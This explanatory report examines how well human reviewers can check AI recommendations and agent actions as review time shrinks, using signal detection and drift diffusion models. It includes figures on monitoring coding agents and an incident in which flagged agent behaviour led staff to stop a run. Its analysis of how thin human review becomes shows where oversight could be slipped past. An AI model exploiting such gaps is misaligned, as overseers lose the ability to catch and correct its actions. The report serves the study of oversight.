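# How much a human can verify as the time to review AI decisions shrinks

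## What does a human reviewer of AI decisions do, and why is there less time for it?

A human reviewer of AI decisions approves or overrides an AI system's recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a payment or a change to a computer program, before it takes effect. A radiologist does this when reading a head scan on which software has already marked a suspected haemorrhage. A programmer does it when a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) asks permission to run a command. Organisations use human review because AI systems make mistakes and, in some fields, because the law requires it.

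A human reviewer adds protection only by finding out whether the AI's recommendation is right. Verification means gathering evidence on that question, which takes longer than clicking to approve. The review window is the time a person has before a recommendation takes effect, and the review time is the time they spend reviewing it. The two can differ greatly, since a reviewer with a ten-minute window may spend four seconds. This report is about how much a person can verify as both shrink.

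### Three different times

Discussions of fast AI tend to conflate three different times. One is decision latency, the time the AI system takes from receiving a case to issuing a recommendation or acting. A short latency doesn't by itself reduce the time for review, and can even increase it. If a case has to be settled within 60 seconds, a system that takes 40 seconds leaves the reviewer 20, while a system that takes one second leaves 59.

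The time a reviewer has for each decision depends on how often requests arrive. Suppose that 20 agents each ask for approval every two minutes. One reviewer then receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each, even though nobody has set a deadline. In general, if *n* agents each ask every *t* seconds, one reviewer has *t*/*n* seconds per request and *k* reviewers have *k* times as much, so giving each request a full minute in this example would take ten people. Lower decision latency reduces the time for review because faster agents ask more often. If these 20 agents asked every minute, one reviewer would have three seconds per request.

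Review is useful only if it finishes before the action becomes irreversible. A clerk can still withdraw a draft letter the next day, but deleting a database that has no backup is irreversible at once. Time in the queue also counts against this limit. If the damage is done after five minutes and the request has waited an hour, a reviewer who needs only ten seconds is still too late.

Suppose the reviewer refuses to hurry and spends 30 seconds on each request (again a number chosen for illustration), and each agent stops until it gets its answer. A full round of the 20 agents then takes ten minutes, of which each agent works for two and is idle for eight. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied its own workforce and found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions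 waiting for a human. The exact match with the 80% in the example is a coincidence. Some of that waiting may also have nothing to do with approvals, since an agent also waits when someone has gone to lunch or has not thought of the next task.

Still, idle agents cost money, which pushes employers to shorten reviews. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply Amdahl's law to this pressure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once AI does most of the work, each further human step that a company removes speeds up the process more than the last one did. On this argument, the pressure on reviewers grows as the rest of the work gets faster, even if the reviewers are no slower than before.

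### How to tell a good reviewer from a fast one

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, like deciding whether a radar blip is an aircraft or noise. The signal here is a wrong recommendation. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they override, and their false override rate is the share of correct ones they override. The table gives both rates for four invented reviewers, who each see the same 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A right call means approving a correct recommendation or overriding a wrong one.

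| Reviewer (illustrative) | Wrong ones overridden, of 50 | Correct ones overridden, of 950 | Errors among approvals | Right calls | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 5.0% | 95.0% | cannot be computed |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 5.0% | 86.0% | 0 |
| Checks, and overrides readily | 40 (80%) | 95 (10%) | 1.2% | 89.5% | 2.1 |
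| Checks, and leans towards approval | 26 (52%) | 19 (2%) | 2.5% | 95.7% | 2.1 |

The reviewer who approves everything verifies nothing, yet makes the right call 95% of the time because the AI does. The reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 errors is right only 89.5% of the time, because there are so many more correct recommendations than errors that even a modest false override rate produces 95 mistakes. A manager who ranked staff by overall accuracy would put the reviewer who never looked above the one who found four-fifths of the errors.

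Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", avoids this problem. It measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, whatever their leaning towards approval. The calculation turns each rate into a position on the standard normal curve (its z-score) and takes the difference:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

For the third reviewer, who overrides readily, this is 0.84 − (−1.28), and for the fourth it is 0.05 − (−2.05), both about 2.1. The two are therefore equally good at telling wrong decisions from right ones, but they differ in how much suspicion they need before they override. In signal detection theory, this leaning is measured by the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. It is 0.2 for the third reviewer and 1.0 for the fourth, and a higher value means the reviewer approves more readily. Which leaning is better depends on the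 consequences of each kind of mistake. If a missed error kills a patient and a false override only leads to a second opinion, the third reviewer is far more valuable than the fourth, despite the lower score.

A reviewer who overrides decisions at random has a d′ of zero, since the two rates are equal. For a reviewer who approves everything, d′ can't be calculated, because a rate of zero has no finite z-score. The record can't show whether that reviewer is good at spotting errors or has never opened a case.

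Published figures for real reviewers of AI agents are scarce. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the company Unless, relays some from Anthropic's announcement of a new default mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, against 89% for an automated check. The low catch rate is more worrying than the high approval rate, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost every command if almost all were harmless. For a rough estimate of the users' d′, we can treat the 3% of prompts they refuse as their false override rate and assume that the approval and catch rates describe comparable prompts, which may not be true. This gives a d′ of about 0.8, well above zero but far below the invented checkers' 2.1. We can't tell from these percentages whether the users lacked time to review the commands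 or had time but didn't use it.

### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction drawn by Baum and Laux between a human *in* the loop and a human *on* the loop. When a human is in the loop, the process produces nothing until that person acts. A human on the loop is outside the process; the system acts by default, and the person can prevent, change or undo what it does. On this account, only the human on the loop performs oversight proper. Someone in the loop who approves outputs as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

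Others classify reviewers differently. Gaube and colleagues say that a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, although that radiologist may also be acting as a gate. The label matters less than what happens when the reviewer is slow. At a gate, a slow reviewer holds up the work, which leaves agents idle and irritates colleagues. A monitored system keeps running while the person reads, and it can do harm in that time. Moving people from gates to monitoring therefore shortens the queue, but they must then catch problems before they become irreversible.

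People can also review an AI system's decisions after it has made them. Faas and colleagues distinguish this asynchronous oversight, in which people read logs afterwards, from synchronous oversight, which happens in real time, and anticipatory oversight, in which people decide beforehand what the system may do. They followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a statistics course with 159 students. Each tutor read anonymised chat logs and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors had little trouble with time pressure and found the work mostly tolerable, but they complained that it was repetitive and that they could not see whether their corrections changed anything. The course had fed their comments back into the assistant only once.

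That complaint touches one of the conditions that researchers set for effective oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they ask what a person needs in order to do that. They name four things:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really change the system or its effects;
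- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it;
- self-control, which includes being able to keep one's attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Someone who only observes does not meet the first condition, and neither does someone with what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The knowledge must be sufficient for the purpose but need not be perfect.

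Time is not on this list, but it affects at least two of the items. Even with a working stop button, a reviewer has no causal power over an action that finished a minute ago, and a reviewer with six seconds to read a forty-page plan has almost no epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues address time more directly. They ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the overseer is able to act, and whether an intervention is feasible. Information can arrive too late, because the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what anyone can still do. The overseer is also more likely to miss a sign that is displayed too briefly. Gaube and colleagues include the time an organisation allots to review among the factors that affect whether oversight works. They describe overseers as accumulating evidence until there is enough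 to justify stepping in, a process that psychologists have modelled mathematically.

More time does not fix problems with the other conditions. The statistics tutors had time and still doubted their influence. But a reviewer with authority, training and good intentions can fail if they have too little time, and their job description will not show whether they have enough.

### How much agents do, and how much people look at

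The best public figures on how agents' working hours compare with employees' come from AI companies, which use their own agents more heavily than most employers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At six to one, an employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. For non-technical staff, reading everything their agents write would fill half the working week. Many employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' pipelines and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions.

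The gap is far wider for safety review, where staff look for agents that misbehave. Anthropic counted around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. Its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful. After automated filtering and AI-written summaries, people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these disclosures that people review about 0.0001% or less of agent activity on the company's most-used internal platform.

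Similarly, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity for staff to review, or roughly 45 a week, and many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The checks took place after the agents had acted, but OpenAI hoped that faster monitoring might eventually allow checks beforehand.

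Reviewing only a tiny percentage of transcripts is not in itself a failure, because most of what agents do is harmless, and 50 well-chosen transcripts may be worth more than 50,000 random ones. People could not read everything anyway. When OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, they produced 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read them to trust the answer, because a machine verified the proof, but few recommendations that reach a reviewer come with such a check.

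Outsiders lack a way to see when human reviewers of AI decisions are falling behind. Anthropic has gone some way towards providing one by publishing figures on the oversight of agents, one of three topics covered in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies also report their "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three lags: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, which they use as an example, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly all of the delay came after the review began, so reporting only how soon staff open a flag would have left it out.

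The measure is also meant to warn of a burst of flags, which would lengthen the second lag. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because 50 is what Anthropic staff review in an ordinary week, and nobody has shown that they couldn't review more. The report acknowledges that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not enough.

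Faster review, however, leaves less time for each flag, and a company could improve its time-to-review-and-patch by having staff glance at each case and close it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair the measure with a second one, the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Companies have begun to run such tests on their automated monitors, but none had published a comparable result for the human reviewers behind them by November 2026.

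## How do sequential-sampling models turn review time into accuracy?

Without published tests of people reviewing AI decisions, we have to estimate how many more errors they would miss if they had less time. Psychologists have long studied a simpler form of this question. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the work back to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. He sorted the answers by how long they had taken and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. Most psychologists now explain such results with sequential-sampling models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence over time and then answers. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which is simple enough that we can use a pocket calculator to work out how accurate a reviewer would be after two, ten or thirty seconds.

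### From batch inspection to the drift diffusion model

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and a statistician named Barnard independently worked out how to choose between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. A typical use is deciding whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept.

The same method works for an AI-written report whose citations a reviewer looks up one at a time. Suppose each citation has a 90% chance of checking out if the report is sound and a 60% chance if it isn't (invented figures). A citation that checks out then multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 1.5, and one that fails divides them by four. A reviewer who starts at even odds and wants 19 to 1 either way before deciding needs eight good citations in a row to approve the report, or three bad ones in a row to reject it. If the results are mixed, the reviewer keeps checking until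 the odds pass one of these limits. This procedure is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) explains that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each good citation adds 0.41 to a running total, each bad one subtracts 1.39, and the total wanders up and down until it reaches a limit. If the observations become ever smaller and more frequent, the steps blur into continuous movement, and the result is the drift diffusion model. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used it to explain how people recognise whether a word was on a list they had learned. In symbols,

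dx = A dt + c dW

The evidence total, x, rises when the reviewer notices something in favour of the recommendation and falls when they notice something against it. In each short interval dt, x changes by a steady amount, A dt, plus a random amount, c dW. The drift rate A is the average speed at which x moves, upwards if the recommendation is right and downwards if it is wrong. The drift is fast for an expert looking at a glaring error and slow for a novice looking at a cluttered screen. The noise c represents whatever makes single pieces of evidence misleading, such as a misread figure or a clue that happens to point the wrong way.

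The model has three more parts. The thresholds are at +z and −z, and the reviewer stops and approves or overrides when the total evidence reaches one of them. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) interprets the distance between them as caution. The starting point is the total before the reviewer weighs any evidence. It is zero for a reviewer with no leaning and closer to the approval threshold for one who expects the AI to be right. Non-decision time is the time the reviewer spends taking in the case and clicking the button, rather than weighing evidence.

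### When the clock ends the review

Suppose first that the reviewer must answer at the moment the window closes, after weighing evidence for T seconds. They approve if the total is above zero and override if it is below. By then the total has moved a distance of AT in the correct direction on average, while noise has spread it out with a standard deviation of c√T. The signal grows faster than the noise, so time helps, but only in proportion to its square root:

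accuracy = Φ(A√T/c)

d′ = 2A√T/c

The function Φ reverses the z-score by turning a position on the standard normal curve into the share of the area below it. A reviewer needs four times as long to double d′. Bogacz and colleagues call this fixed-time setting the interrogation paradigm. They note that no decision rule makes fewer errors than the model's when the amount of evidence is fixed and the two answers are equally likely. The formula therefore gives the best accuracy a reviewer with this drift rate and noise can reach in the window.

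A hypothetical reviewer needs one second of non-decision time and has a sensitivity of d′ = 0.5√(t − 1) after t seconds (A/c = 0.25). This reviewer would be right about 60% of the time after 2 seconds, 69% after 5, 77% after 10 and 91% after 30. With the same parameters, the person in the earlier example who had six seconds for each of 20 agents' requests would be right about 71% of the time. If the agents asked twice as often, the person would have three seconds per request and be right about 64% of the time.

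Non-decision time makes cuts to short windows especially harmful to accuracy. Halving a 30-second window lowers the hypothetical reviewer's accuracy from 91% to 83%, but halving a two-second window leaves no time to gather evidence, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

These accuracies apply equally to right and wrong recommendations because the reviewer favors neither approving nor overriding. At five seconds, the reviewer catches 69% of the errors but also overrides 31% of the correct recommendations, which no employer would accept for long. A real reviewer would lean towards approval, which changes how strongly an approval indicates that the recommendation is correct.

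Several people working together can partly make up for a short review time. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, extend the model to groups, such as teams that supervise automated machines, and show that people who keep sharing their evidence average out one another's noise. With perfect sharing and independent noise, four copies of the invented reviewer would do as well in 5 seconds as one would in 17. But they would have to tell each other everything they noticed as they noticed it, and the model leaves out the time this takes. Their noise would also not be independent if all four fell for the same plausible mistake.

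### Why extra time eventually stops helping

Under the square-root formula, accuracy approaches 100% as review time grows, however hard the item is. Ratcliff faced this problem in memory experiments and solved it by letting the drift rate vary between items, since people remember some words better than others. AI errors also vary in how easy they are to detect. Anyone would spot a misplaced decimal point, but a false claim can look more convincing the longer one reads.

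If the drift rate varies between cases with a standard deviation of η around its average A, sensitivity becomes

d′ = (2A/η) / √(1 + c²/(η²T))

When T is small, this formula is almost the same as the earlier one. As T grows, the reviewer averages out the noise within each case, so the fraction under the root shrinks towards zero and d′ approaches a ceiling of 2A/η. The remaining errors come from cases in which the evidence itself favours the wrong answer, and more of the same evidence only makes the reviewer surer of that answer.

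The table adds a ceiling of 2 to the invented reviewer. With that ceiling, the evidence is misleading in 16% of cases.

| Review time (illustrative) | d′ without a ceiling | Accuracy | d′ with a ceiling of 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 | 69% | 0.9 | 67% |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 | 77% | 1.2 | 73% |
| 30 seconds | 2.7 | 91% | 1.6 | 79% |
| 60 seconds | 3.8 | 97% | 1.8 | 81% |
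| Unlimited | no limit | 100% | 2.0 | 84% |

The ceiling makes no visible difference to accuracy at two seconds but lowers it from 91% to 79% at thirty. Someone who tested this reviewer only in short reviews would have trouble detecting the ceiling and might promise 91% accuracy for 30-second reviews. Extending the review from 30 to 60 seconds adds only about two points. To do much better, the reviewer needs more expertise or different evidence, such as the original records.

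Psychologists can also measure a time-accuracy curve directly. Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014) describe one way to do this, the response-signal method, in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*. People see a stimulus, wait for a tone, and then have at most about 300 milliseconds to respond. The experimenter varies the delay before the tone and calculates accuracy (d′) for each delay. Ratcliff tested the diffusion model with one such experiment, in which people judged whether a letter belonged to a set they had just seen, and the delays ranged from 7 milliseconds to about 4 seconds.

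Many researchers summarise the results with a curve that the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren proposed:

d′ = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t greater than δ, and zero before that

δ is the time at which a reviewer starts to do better than chance. Putting the disputed figure at the top of the screen would make δ earlier. The rate β determines how quickly the reviewer's sensitivity then approaches its ceiling, and it is halfway there 0.69/β seconds after δ. The ceiling λ is the sensitivity the reviewer would reach with unlimited time, given what they know and what the case file contains.

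A reviewer can be good on one of these measures and poor on another. For example, a quick generalist might have λ = 1.5, β = 0.3 and δ = 1 second, and a slow specialist λ = 3, β = 0.05 and δ = 3 seconds. After five seconds the generalist has a d′ of 1.0 and the specialist only 0.3. After thirty seconds the specialist leads by 2.2 to 1.5. Their d′ values are equal at about 17 seconds, so an organisation that cuts its review window below that should also switch from the specialist to the generalist.

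Wickelgren offered the curve only as an example and wrote that "no one knows the correct mathematical form". Ivanoff and colleagues add that real accuracy sometimes rises more slowly at first than the curve allows. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes Wickelgren's curve as very similar to the one that follows from the diffusion model, but the two can differ at long times. For example, both could have a ceiling of 2 and reach half of it at the same time, a little over five seconds after evidence starts to build up. Wickelgren's curve would then reach 90% of the ceiling after 18 seconds, and the diffusion curve, with the invented reviewer's parameters, after 68. Data from short reviews alone could therefore mislead a manager about when further reading stops being worthwhile.

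### When the reviewer chooses when to stop

Most reviewers may answer before the window closes. In the diffusion model they do so as soon as the evidence reaches either threshold. For a reviewer with a fixed drift rate and no leaning,

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between 0 and 1 here and equals the accuracy minus the error rate. Non-decision time is added to the result.

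Raising the threshold makes the reviewer slower and more accurate. With c set to 1 and no ceiling, the invented reviewer has A = 0.25. A threshold of 4 gives 88% accuracy and an average review time of 13 seconds, including one second of non-decision time. Halving the threshold to 2 cuts the average review time to under 5 seconds and lowers accuracy to 73%.

Reviewers need much less time when they can decide when to stop. The hypothetical reviewer needs a fixed 30 seconds per case to be right 91% of the time, but can match that accuracy in an average of 16 seconds by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. The reviewer saves time on cases where the clues agree early, and can spend it on cases where they conflict.

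Decision times have a long tail, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones, so a reviewer who averages 16 seconds sometimes needs much longer. If a manager set that average from the logs as a time limit, it would cut off the slow cases, and accuracy would fall from 91% to 83% at best. Real review windows usually work like this, since reviewers can answer early but can't continue past the deadline.

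A long review also doesn't show that the reviewer verified the decision carefully. If the evidence is useless, so that A is zero, noise alone eventually carries the total to a threshold. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2018) gives the mean decision time in this case, which is z²/c² for a reviewer with no leaning. With a threshold of 4, the invented reviewer would spend 17 seconds per case on average, four more than with good evidence, and be right half the time.

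When drift varies between cases, a reviewer's wrong answers can take longer than the right ones, because most errors happen when drift is low, and low drift also slows decisions. Slow approvals in an audit log may therefore be less reliable than fast ones, even though the same reviewer would do better on every case with a longer window. If the starting point varies instead, errors can be faster than correct answers, because a total that begins near the wrong threshold can reach it quickly.

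### Racing totals and plain guesses

The drift diffusion model keeps one total of evidence, so evidence for approval also counts against overriding. Brown and Heathcote's linear ballistic accumulator keeps a separate total for each answer, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Each total rises in a straight line, without noise. Heathcote and Love (2012) explain in *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* that errors arise because the starting levels and speeds vary from case to case.

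Suppose a recommendation is wrong, and the approval total starts at 40 and gains 5 points a second while the override total starts at 10 and gains 8. With a threshold of 80, approval wins after 8 seconds, when override would have needed 8.75. With a threshold of 100, override wins after 11.25 seconds because it has had time to make up for its lower start. But if approval happened to gain 9 points a second, it would win at any threshold. Accuracy in the race model therefore also has a ceiling, for much the same reason as in the diffusion model with variable drift.

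People under time pressure may do something cruder than either model describes. In the fast-guess model, which Heitz recounts, they either examine a case properly or guess at once, and time pressure only changes how often they guess. A reviewer who examined 54% of cases properly, got all of those right and guessed the rest would be right 77% of the time. The invented reviewer is equally accurate with ten seconds on every case, so average accuracy would not show that the guesser had left nearly half the cases unreviewed.

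In experiments in the early 1970s, when people had to distinguish colours or shapes that were easy to tell apart, the results fitted a mixture of guesses and accurate answers. With harder shapes, people still guessed at times, but accuracy still varied with time after the experimenter removed the likely guesses. People therefore seem able to answer from partial evidence, at least in hard tasks, though the spread of review times matters as well as the average when applying the models to reviewers.

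### Does hurry change only the threshold?

The calculations for the hypothetical reviewer hold the drift rate fixed while the available time changes. This follows the common assumption that people told to hurry lower their thresholds but still gather evidence as well as before. If that assumption is wrong, a reviewer's performance in an unhurried test is a poor guide to their performance under time pressure.

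The largest body of data supports the assumption fairly well. *Reexamining the effects of speed-accuracy instructions with a diffusion-model-based analysis* (2023) covers four large experiments with more than a million responses and lets every parameter differ between the speed and accuracy conditions. Most of the difference was in the thresholds.

Other results suggest that emphasizing speed changes more than the threshold. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people make 5,000 perceptual judgements each, at five levels of difficulty and under five degrees of emphasis on speed. They found patterns that the diffusion model can't reproduce if only the threshold changes. Heathcote and Love reached a similar conclusion when they applied the linear ballistic accumulator to data from people telling words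 from non-words. For the model to fit as well as a rival race model, they had to attribute much of the effect of the speed instructions to changes in how evidence accumulated.

Researchers can't observe a drift rate directly. They infer it from answers and response times, and the estimate depends partly on the model they choose. Dutilh and colleagues gave 17 teams of experts the same 14 data sets without telling them what the experimenters had manipulated. The teams mostly agreed, but their choices of method affected their conclusions. In earlier validation studies that their paper reviews, encouraging caution sometimes changed the estimated drift rate or non-decision time as well as the thresholds.

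Brain recordings have deepened the disagreement. In one experiment, 20 people judged which way dots on a screen were moving, with either 1.6 seconds or about half a second to answer, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In the standard diffusion model, the short deadline nearly halved the distance between the thresholds, lowered the drift rate by 12% and cut non-decision time by about 160 milliseconds. A second model, with some values taken from the recordings, fitted the same behaviour better, but its drift rate was 39% higher under the short deadline.

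The second model includes urgency, a signal that pushes a person to answer regardless of the evidence. Leaving urgency out can distort the estimate of drift, because the standard model has to account for early answers some other way. A brain signal that seems to track evidence but not urgency also rose more steeply before responses under the short deadline, which supports the second model. People may have concentrated harder to recover some of the accuracy they lost by answering early.

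In tasks this fast, the quality of the evidence may also change during the decision. *Vision for the blind* estimates that the quality of the evidence people extract from moving dots improves for roughly the first 400 milliseconds and then stays constant. A half-second deadline forces people to rely heavily on the early, poorer evidence, so fitting a model that assumes constant quality could yield a lower drift rate.

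For the invented reviewer without a ceiling, accuracy at five seconds is 69% if hurry leaves the drift rate unchanged. It would be 67% under the estimate that drift falls by 12%, and 76% under the estimate that it rises by 39%. This range is an illustration, since it applies changes measured in half-second judgements of moving dots to a much longer task. Even 76% is well below the 91% that the same reviewer reaches with thirty seconds, so concentrating harder would recover only part of the accuracy lost with the shorter window.

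## When does an approval stop carrying information?

With five seconds per case, the hypothetical reviewer is right 69% of the time if they have no bias toward approving or rejecting. An AI system that is right 95% of the time is more accurate on its own, so a reviewer who knows how reliable it is should rarely overrule it after five seconds of reading. It then makes sense to approve almost everything, and the approvals give hardly any indication of which recommendations are right.

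### A test for informative approvals

An approval is informative if the recommendations a reviewer approves are wrong less often than recommendations in general. Write p for the AI's error rate, H for the catch rate and F for the false override rate. The error rate among approved recommendations is then

p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

An approved recommendation is less likely to be wrong than an unreviewed one exactly when the reviewer overrides a larger share of wrong recommendations than of correct ones. This can hold even if the reviewer rarely overrides anything. If the reviewer overrides at random, the two shares are equal and an approval carries no information. If the reviewer overrides a larger share of the correct recommendations, an approved recommendation is more likely to be wrong than an unreviewed one.

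When errors are rare, an approval multiplies the risk of error by about (1 − H)/(1 − F). The Claude Code users mentioned earlier caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused 3% of all prompts, which gives a factor of 0.89 under the same rough assumptions as before. If 2% of commands were dangerous, about 1.8% of the approved ones still would be. Those approvals pass the test, but they reduce the risk only slightly.

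Mutual information puts a size on this. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here the reviewer's verdict and whether the recommendation is wrong. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the uncertainty about whether any given one is right is only 0.29 bits, because guessing "it's right" is usually correct. The mutual information is 0.29 bits minus the average uncertainty that remains among approved and overridden recommendations, weighted by how common each verdict is. A reviewer who never made a mistake would score 0.29 bits, and one who overrides at random would score zero.

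The score is zero only when H equals F. It is positive even when H is below F, because a reliably wrong reviewer is also informative. A positive score therefore shows that approvals are informative only if H is greater than F.

### How much evidence should it take to override?

Before the reviewer reads anything, the odds are 19 to 1 that a recommendation from this AI is right. Evidence multiplies those odds. If a missed error and a false override are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence favours error by more than 19 to 1. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the general rule from signal detection theory to people who check AI-assisted work in a job-skills test. Leaving out any rewards for correct calls, the evidence must exceed

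β = (odds that the recommendation is right) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

The catch rate follows from β and d′. Put the evidence on a scale where positive values count against the recommendation. Let it average d′/2 for wrong recommendations and −d′/2 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Evidence of strength x then favours error by a factor of exp(d′x), so the reviewer overrides when x is greater than ln β/d′. This gives

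catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

false override rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′)

With β = 19, ln β is 2.94. The table applies these formulas to the invented reviewer, using the version without a ceiling on d′.

| Review time (illustrative, equal costs) | d′ | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors among approvals | Information in the verdict, of 0.29 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.00% | 0.000 |
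| 5 seconds | 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 4.97% | 0.001 |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 | 11% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.017 |
| 30 seconds | 2.7 | 60% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.12 |

At two seconds, this reviewer catches fewer than one error in 100 million. At five seconds, an approval lowers the chance that a recommendation is wrong only from 5% to 4.97%, and an auditor would have to recheck more than a million approved recommendations to detect the difference. An objection after five seconds is much more informative, because it raises that chance from 5% to 57%. But the reviewer objects to only about six recommendations in 10,000, so the verdicts as a whole carry almost no information.

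The results are much worse if some errors look convincing however long the reviewer reads. With d′ capped at 2, as in the earlier example, the reviewer catches 15% of errors in 30 seconds instead of 60%, and only 32% with unlimited time. By contrast, a reviewer who leaned neither way was right in 84% of cases with unlimited time.

### The cut-off depends on the stakes and on the AI

Now suppose that a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false override. Then β is 19/20, or 0.95, and a reviewer with no evidence either way would override everything, because a 5% chance of losing 20 is slightly worse than a 95% chance of losing 1.

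| Review time (illustrative, a missed error costs 20 times as much) | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors among approvals | Information in the verdict, of 0.29 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64% | 44% | 3.3% | 0.005 |
| 5 seconds | 71% | 33% | 2.2% | 0.021 |
| 10 seconds | 78% | 24% | 1.5% | 0.045 |
| 30 seconds | 91% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.12 |

At five seconds the reviewer now catches most errors, and an approved recommendation is less than half as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one. But the reviewer also overrides a third of the correct recommendations, which is almost nine correct recommendations for every error caught. An organisation that installed the AI to save work could press the reviewer to override less, whatever its official safety policy, and the results would then move back towards those in the earlier table.

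A reviewer catches half of all errors when d′² = 2 ln β, which for the invented reviewer takes 1 + 8 ln β seconds. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, that is 12 seconds when the AI is right 80% of the time, 25 seconds at 95% and 43 seconds at 99.5%. Short reviews therefore become less informative as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Treating a missed error as twice as bad shortens each of these times by about five and a half seconds.

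Therefore, no single number of seconds marks the point below which approvals stop carrying information. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a signal detection model of people who take advice from an AI. In the model, leaning towards neither acceptance nor rejection works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and leaning towards acceptance works better when the AI is more accurate.

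Better AI could also slow the gathering of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the person and the AI as drawing on a common pool of cues, so each adds less when their cues overlap more. A ten-second review is unlikely to expose the AI's mistakes if the AI has already used everything the reviewer would notice in that time.

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and weighs it correctly. A reviewer who overestimates the AI will demand too much evidence before objecting. A rise in the catch rate may therefore mean only that the reviewer has become more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in language models that check other models' work.

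### What the reviewer noticed and what the verdict shows

Both tables describe the same reviewer gathering the same evidence. Five seconds of review yields about 0.033 bits of information about whether the recommendation is wrong. The reviewer's verdict retains 0.021 bits when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, but only 0.001 when the two are equally bad. In the second case, reducing the evidence to a yes or a no loses nearly all of the information.

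Suppose a reviewer finds evidence that is four times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. The chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 5% to 17%, which is still well short of 50%, so the reviewer approves it. In the log, this approval looks the same as one for a recommendation that seemed flawless.

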